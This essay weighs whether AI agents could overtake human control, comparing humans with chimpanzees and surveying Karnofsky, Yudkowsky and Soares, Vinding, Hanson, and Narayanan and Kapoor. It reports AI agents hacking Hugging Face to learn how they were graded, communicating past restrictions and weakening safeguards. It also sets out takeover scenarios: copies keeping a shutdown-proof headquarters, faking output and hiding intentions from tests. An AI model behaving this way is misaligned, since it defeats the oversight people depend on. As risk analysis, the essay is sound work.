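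Johnston and colleagues found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. Much of the increase must have come from people learning to delegate, since legal work at OpenAI probably didn't become 13 times easier to automate in seven months. Better models probably helped too, and OpenAI's staff don't have to worry about the price the way a small law firm does.

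Outside the company, adoption is lower and more uneven, but the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest among people outside software development. More than 10 percent of users now manage at least three agents at once at some point each week.

AI agents sometimes act without permission. Hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to find out how they were being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses this and related incidents, including some in which agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. EconoTimes also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

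AI agents could find flaws in software, but people still controlled the machines and electricity that the agents needed, and could shut them off. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI closed the service that provided isolated training environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that some training later resumed under tighter security, while reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release stayed paused for two weeks.

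That physical dependence is harder to remove than a rule about permissions. To operate without people, an AI system would need another way to make its chips, repair its cooling and keep its power stations running. Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could do such work, because every project in the index can be done on a computer.

### Systems that mostly don't seek power

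Perhaps today's agents have not taken control partly because they aren't trying to. Researchers call a system aligned if it tries to do what its developers and users intend. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) told colleagues at Anthropic that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but was very worried about future ones.

RohanS (2026) quantified a similar view in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*. He was about 90 percent confident that current systems strike a reasonable balance between what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he gave an 80 percent chance that this would stay true up to early superintelligences, which implies a 72 percent chance that both hold. But he thought the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI could exceed 10 percent even then, because of what such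 systems might do on the few remaining inputs.

Copying makes rare failures matter more. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a failure that occurred once in a million messages would have happened 2,500 times a day.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In a wider scan of about 481 million of its transcripts, Anthropic found no other case as severe.

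The overall rate of four cases in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, makes the models look safer than the evidence warrants, because most of those transcripts gave a model no opportunity to break into anything. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and it found three of the four cases, or one in 47,000. Anthropic also used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the wider scan flagged, and a model reviewing a transcript may miss the same things that another copy missed while writing it.

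Good behaviour by a weak system is also hard to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, asked RohanS whether the first claim would also be true of enslaved people. They would mostly have done what they were asked, whatever they wanted, because open resistance was so likely to fail. Language models may have no comparable wishes, but we can't conclude that from their compliance alone.

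Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that was both widespread and undetected. In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed that argument in an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

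The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. If their doubt is justified, a more capable model with the same goals and safeguards could be considerably more dangerous.

### Which explanations will lapse?

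Missing abilities are the explanation most likely to lapse soon. A rough way to extrapolate a success rate is to use its odds, the number of successes per failure. If *p* is the success rate:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

OpenAI's rate for two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23 to 46 percent in seven months, which multiplied the odds by about 2.9. Multiplying them by the same factor again gives 71 percent in May 2027. The same calculation for the other measures gives:

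| Measure | Earlier | Latest | If the odds grow equally fast again |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two-to-four-hour tasks | 23 percent, March 2026 | 46 percent, October 2026 | 71 percent, May 2027 |
| OpenAI, four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13 percent, March 2026 | 35 percent, October 2026 | 66 percent, May 2027 |
| Remote Labor Index, best score | 2.5 percent, October 2025 | 16.1 percent, July 2026 | 59 percent, April 2027 |

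Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest. At this pace, agents would reach the 93 percent success rate needed for an even chance of completing ten shorter tasks in a row around the spring of 2028. It could happen sooner, since Cotra thinks the recent acceleration at Anthropic points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers have projected.

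Weak learning should also stop holding AI back if developers find a safe way to update models in use, though nobody can predict from a success rate when that will happen. The chip shortage will ease for any fixed level of ability, because capacity is growing and the cost per task is falling. The newest and most demanding models may stay scarce for much longer.

A system doesn't automatically stop needing human permission when it becomes more capable. A company can refuse to let even a brilliant agent move money or change its own safeguards. But as agents improve, the company gives up more by refusing, especially if competitors delegate more. People are already handing over longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half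 of 2026. Dependence on humans for physical work should last longer, because robots and factories take time to build.

Whether systems seek power depends on how developers train them, so future systems could seek it more or less than current ones do. A more capable model might understand its instructions better and follow them more faithfully, or it might be better at pursuing an unintended goal without getting caught. As models become more capable, safety will depend increasingly on their goals and on the permissions people give them.

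### The long delay in human history

Human dominance also came late. *Homo sapiens* existed by about 230,000 years ago, but farming began only around 12,000 years ago, so people spent about 95 percent of that time as foragers. Hunters probably helped wipe out many large animals before farming began, but people gained the power to decide the fate of whole forests, and the chimpanzees in them, only in recent centuries.

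Humans 100,000 years ago had much larger brains than the other great apes but had achieved little with them. Individuals were already highly capable, but they lived in small groups, and knowledge accumulated slowly and was easily lost. An advantage can therefore exist long before it has much effect. AI has almost the opposite problem, since copying, speed and broad knowledge are already in place but individual agents are unreliable. If they become reliable, they won't need thousands of years to multiply and accumulate knowledge.

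The delay so far is evidence against some views. Suppose we start by giving equal chances to three: that copying, speed and breadth are enough for dominance with any useful model, that they are enough only once agents are dependable, and that they are never enough. If the first were true, people would probably have lost control by now, so say the delay had only a 10 percent chance. If either of the others were true, we would expect people to still be in control. Updating on the delay lowers the first view from 33 percent to about 5 and raises each of the others to about 48. It doesn't help us choose between those two, which is the choice that matters.

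Whether the delay counts as long also depends on the speed of growth. Something ten doublings short of a threshold has reached only about a thousandth of it and can easily look negligible. Ancient foragers doubled their numbers about every 1,700 years, so ten doublings took them about 17,000 years. The world's AI computing capacity has recently doubled about every seven months. At that rate ten doublings take just under six years, and ChatGPT has been out for only four.

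## Do these features outweigh the advantages humans hold?

If AI agents do become dependable, humans will still face them from a much better position than chimpanzees had when they faced humans. Chimpanzees didn't design the first humans or own anything that humans needed to stay alive. People today have five advantages that chimpanzees lacked, and each could wear away at a different level of AI ability:

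| Human advantage | Machine feature that could erode it | When that would happen |
|---|---|---|
| People build and train AI systems | Self-modification | When AI does most AI research and people can't check its changes |
| People understand minds in the abstract | Breadth, including knowledge of how people test models | When a model can reliably tell a test from real use and hide its intentions |
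| People hold the money, institutions and hardware | Copying and speed, which make AI labour cheap | For decisions, when agents are dependable on long jobs; for hardware, when machines can build and repair it alone |
| People can use AI themselves | Speed and breadth, which make AI's work hard to check | Task by task, wherever people do best by deferring |
| Rival owners may control different AI systems | Shared learning, and copying of one model everywhere | When AI systems can keep agreements with one another, or one developer gets far ahead |

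Copying AI systems helps whoever controls the chips they run on. While people control the chips, a million more copies give them a million more workers, some of which can look for security flaws or monitor other copies. The copies become a disadvantage for people only once people lose control.

### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky asks who would win if AI systems turned against people, not whether they would. He assumes that each system can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and that the systems co-ordinate. The several hundred million copies in his scenario would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more chips. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. On this view, AI with only human-level ability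 could threaten everyone.

Karnofsky argues that switching off servers might not stop the AI copies, because they would need only one "headquarters" that was safe from shutdown. They might bribe or threaten people into renting servers for them, or fake their output so that a company thought its machines were doing ordinary work. Limiting the number of AI systems wouldn't remove the danger either, because a single escaped system could multiply on rented machines.

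A simple headcount shows how much depends on the copies acting together. Suppose there are *H* human workers and *A* equally able AI workers. A share *q* of the AI workers turns against people, and the rest keep working for them. The rebels outnumber everyone else if:

*qA* > *H* + (1 − *q*)*A*, which means *q* > ½(1 + *H*/*A*)

| AI workers per human worker | Share of AI workers that must turn |
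|---|---|
| 0.1 | Impossible, even if all of them turn |
| 2 | More than 75 percent |
| 10 | More than 55 percent |
| 100 | More than 50.5 percent |

At Karnofsky's starting population, people would outnumber the copies even if every copy rebelled. As the copies multiply, the share of them that would have to rebel to outnumber everyone else falls, but never below half. A small group of rebels could still win through surprise, better weapons or control of the power grid.

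Copying also makes a revolt more likely to be all or nothing. If one copy would turn on people in some situation, other copies with the same weights probably would too. Using models from rival companies offers some protection, because if one company's model revolted, the others would still be on the human side. Karnofsky doubts that this would help if AI systems in general had different goals from people and were willing to co-ordinate. But two systems with different unintended goals would not necessarily be allies. Each might gain by helping the other escape human control, or by reporting the other to people who could reward it for doing so.

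Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that in civil wars people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance of success. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was one such warning sign, and stopping such agents would be much harder if they had their own headquarters.

### A wider gap than the one between apes and humans

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that AI will go well beyond human ability. Their companion page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* compares intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one new neutron on average and runs away if each releases slightly more. Human brains may have crossed a similar threshold by growing three or four times larger with only slight changes in design. AI models can grow much faster. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights. GPT-4 came four years later, and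 an unofficial estimate puts it at 1.8 trillion, about 1,200 times as many.

They admit that nobody knows what the human threshold was. Language and science may not be thresholds for AI, since language models had some knowledge of both from the start. The threshold for AI could instead be long-term memory, continual learning, or the ability to build better AI. This uncertainty is a good reason to expect surprises, but we can't infer from it whether there is another threshold or how close it is.

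The book's page on how smart a superintelligence could get estimates that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, which is far beyond anything now on sale. It assumes that imitating one firing of a neuron takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then imitate a million firings a second, compared with about 100 for a neuron. The estimate is a rough guide to what physics allows, so it is stronger evidence that machines could become much faster than people than that they will do so soon.

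*The Problem*, published by MIRI, the research institute that Soares leads, gives two more reasons to doubt that AI will stop near human level. One is that developers can sometimes get ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips, which is easier than widening the human birth canal to fit larger brains. The other is that within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against professionals to never losing one.

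Humans build and train AI, which seems like the clearest difference between their situation and that of chimpanzees, but MIRI thinks this protects people much less than one might expect. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. For example, evolution "trained" humans to leave descendants, but they developed a taste for sugar and fat that leads them to eat junk food. Training against dangerous thoughts might also teach a model to conceal them. Unlike evolution, developers can study what they have made, form a theory of what went wrong and train again, but this helps only if they detect the problem while they still have control.

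Yudkowsky and Soares say their conclusion doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, because it requires only that AI eventually surpasses people. A commenter on *The Problem* disagrees, and thinks a takeover would be about a third as likely if there were three years of near-human systems before anything clearly superhuman. People could use that time to study how such systems misbehave, improve security and use AI to work on alignment. How much the extra time helps depends heavily on whether those systems do the work honestly.

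People are unlikely to keep up with AI by improving their own brains. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to fitting a horse with 1908 technology and racing it against a Model T. But a person can drive a car without being as fast as one, so the comparison leaves open whether people can stay in charge by using AI.

### A leap that can happen only once

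Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the comparison with chimpanzees deceptive. Humans went from no symbolic language to having one, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal of it. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" steps and argues that nobody can repeat them. An AI might improve on what humans know about biology, but it couldn't take the field from nothing to the theory of evolution, because people have already done that. Most of this change also happened between early and modern humans, through culture, so it is weak evidence of what a better individual brain would achieve.

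Humans can therefore understand a more capable mind in ways that a chimpanzee can't. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the claim that future machines would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson argues that goldfish don't understand people mainly because goldfish can't think abstractly at all. People have computer science, economics and game theory, which apply to minds far more capable than their own.

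The essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that cleverer animals don't generally dominate. Leopards kill chimpanzees, though chimpanzees are presumably cleverer. If humans are the only example of dominance through intelligence, they may have crossed a single threshold that AI can't cross again.

To argue that the range of human ability is wide, Vinding turns to chess. Computers took more than four decades to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and one estimate for perfect play is around 3,600. By this measure, the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But a rating gap of *D* points gives the weaker player an expected score of:

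1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

A gap of 718 points gives the weaker player an expected score of 1.6 percent. The best human would therefore lose almost every game to a perfect player, even though human skill is close to the ceiling by Vinding's measure. The ceiling may also be higher than 3,600, since the best chess programs are already rated above that on lists where they play one another, although these ratings aren't directly comparable with human ratings.

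Vinding's argument is better evidence about how large AI's advantage over humans could become than about how large it would need to be for humans to lose. The peoples whom the conquistadors defeated also had language and cumulative culture, so one side can lose without entirely lacking an ability that the other has. Abstract understanding is also of limited help. Somebody who knows exactly how a chess program works can predict that it will win, but not which move it will play. Economics and computer science can help people design tests and safeguards for AI, but they won't reveal whether a particular model is lying.

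### When rivals can use an invention too

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson offered a different explanation for why humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees. Useful genes can't easily cross from one species to another, so better hominin brains could spread only as hominins spread. Human inventions also spread through imitation and talk, which limits the first group's lead. Hanson asked what would stop an AI developer's inventions from leaking in the same way.

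Yudkowsky replied that leaks between AI systems wouldn't help human brains, because a person can't install a better learning algorithm or faster neurons. That is true, but a person who owns chips can run a model that has them. Leaks therefore help people as long as they control their own AI systems, but would help only the AI systems if people lost that control.

Recent experience supports Hanson on how fast capabilities spread between developers. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. But a lag of a few months matters more if progress speeds up. If progress becomes twice as fast, a rival six months behind lacks advances that would previously have taken a year. A rival that obtains a leaked method also still needs the chips to use it.

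Hanson also asked why an AI system would fight when it could trade. Economists have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in what it does comparatively well. But this assumes that neither takes what the other owns. If the electricity that supports one person could run copies of the system that produce more than that person can offer, a system with no concern for people might gain more by taking the electricity. Laws and force would then protect people better than their usefulness as trading partners.

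### Slow adoption and many kinds of control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Modern humans have far more power than their distant ancestors, despite having much the same biology, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the useful comparison is between AI and people using AI.

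They expect there to be few real tasks at which AI will far outperform such people, as it has at chess. They predict, for example, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In tests of persuasion, people usually have to give up very little, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity. Where work needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

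They also think that AI will change the economy over decades. Electric power barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their factories before they gained much from it. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Slow adoption gives people time to find and fix failures. For example, nobody would give a more important job to a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly.

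Narayanan and Kapoor point out that control doesn't require a person to approve every action. Companies can audit systems, give each one access only to what it needs, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when something goes wrong. Automatic rules also help against a cleverer opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A contributor to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that a driver who visibly can't swerve beats a rational opponent, however clever. Likewise, an AI system can't persuade a circuit breaker to let it continue, though it might find a flaw in one.

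One of several weak points in their case is that AI developers adopt AI faster than anyone else. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforces of leading laboratories would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. A dangerous system could therefore gain a lot of influence inside its developer while hospitals and banks were still testing older models.

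Another objection is that the least careful organizations may matter most. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Hitler in public after an update. The company soon had Grok running again, and the chatbot kept its users. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces are where a loss of control could do the most damage. Early tests may not settle the matter either, because a system that can recognize tests might pass them all. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals, but METR's reviewers were less confident in Anthropic's methods.

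Gradual change may not keep people in control either. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's slow early effects don't show that it will keep behaving like earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. An executive who approves whatever the system recommends is formally in control but no longer decides much. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has already happened in chess, where a person teamed with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it.

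The journalist Derek Thompson praised Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow economic change but disagreed with them about AI's dangers. They replied in their May 2026 newsletter that they had never relied on slow adoption to prevent misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Safety from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. Slow adoption would also give people little protection from an AI system that escaped its developer, because the system wouldn't have to wait for customers to reorganize their factories.

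### Which humans?

The comparison with chimpanzees treats humans as a single group, but a few companies and governments control most of the advanced chips. Large institutions now need the co-operation of many people, who can refuse. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, gives the example of soldiers who would not fire on civilians. A commander with an automated army wouldn't need soldiers' consent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI.

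Copying makes this danger worse even if every copy is perfectly obedient. Spreading powerful AI among rival owners reduces the risk of tyranny, provided that no owner gets far ahead, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will carelessly cause an accident.

### Strong on one measure, weak on another

Each machine feature has a different effect on the threshold, the time and the ceiling:

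| Feature | Threshold | Time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Strong: many ordinary minds may be enough | Strong until chips run out | Weak: copies share blind spots |
| Speed | Moderate: it can decide contests between near-equals | Moderate: experiments and factories still take time | Weak for an unchanged mind |
| Shared learning | Weak while copies in use can't pool lessons | Potentially strong, if they could | Moderate: knowledge could keep accumulating |
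| Breadth | Moderate: one agent can replace a small team of experts | Weak: every new model already has it | Weak alone: it comes mostly from what people have written |
| Self-modification | Weak: a system must already be good at AI research | Uncertain: improvements may get harder to find | Strong |

Karnofsky's argument depends only on copying's effect on the threshold, so it could hold even if Vinding is right about the ceiling. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends more on self-modification and a high ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is about time.

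As long as AI agents are unreliable and people control the chips, these features don't outweigh the human advantages, and copying adds to those advantages. Agents with dependable, roughly human-level ability could tip the balance if most copies turned against people at once and could keep control of their hardware. A system far above human level in most skills would threaten nearly all the human advantages at once, because people could no longer check its research or advice. People's safety would then depend mainly on the system's goals and on whether it still needed them.

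### Where the sides disagree

According to Lawfare's review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. The other writers disagree on much the same points. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can use AI to supervise AI, but MIRI expects the supervisors to have the same hidden faults as the systems they check. Karnofsky assumes that AI systems would act together. If he is right, people would lose much of the protection that comes from the systems having rival owners. Hanson expects inventions to spread before any system gets far ahead, while Yudkowsky thinks a system that improves itself could pull ahead faster than its inventions leak to others.

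They also need a view on how long AI will depend on human physical labor. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates this with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Their test is whether AI systems could keep growing in number if every human died, which would require machines to run the mines, power stations and chip factories. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not pass this test within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks it may never happen.

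Lee bases his view partly on delivery robots and self-driving cars, which spread slowly even after they worked well. Robots also break down, and today's robot hands are much worse than human ones. Chip factories depend on tacit knowledge, and Lee thinks that if all their workers vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart them from textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have strong reasons to train AI on that knowledge, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She thinks software limits robots more than hardware does, in which case progress in AI would make existing robots far more useful.

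AI could become dangerous before it is fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running. If AI needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, a takeover could succeed with the help of a small group of people whom the AI had threatened or won over. Lee doubts that the number will fall that low any time soon, because even a mine in Chile that is 99 percent automated needs somebody there to do the rest.

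Cotra wants someone to measure how many people AI depends on and track the number. To fall from ten million to one thousand in ten years, the number would have to halve about every nine months. To fall that far in 50 years, it would have to halve only every three years and nine months. A few years of good data could show which pace is closer to the truth.
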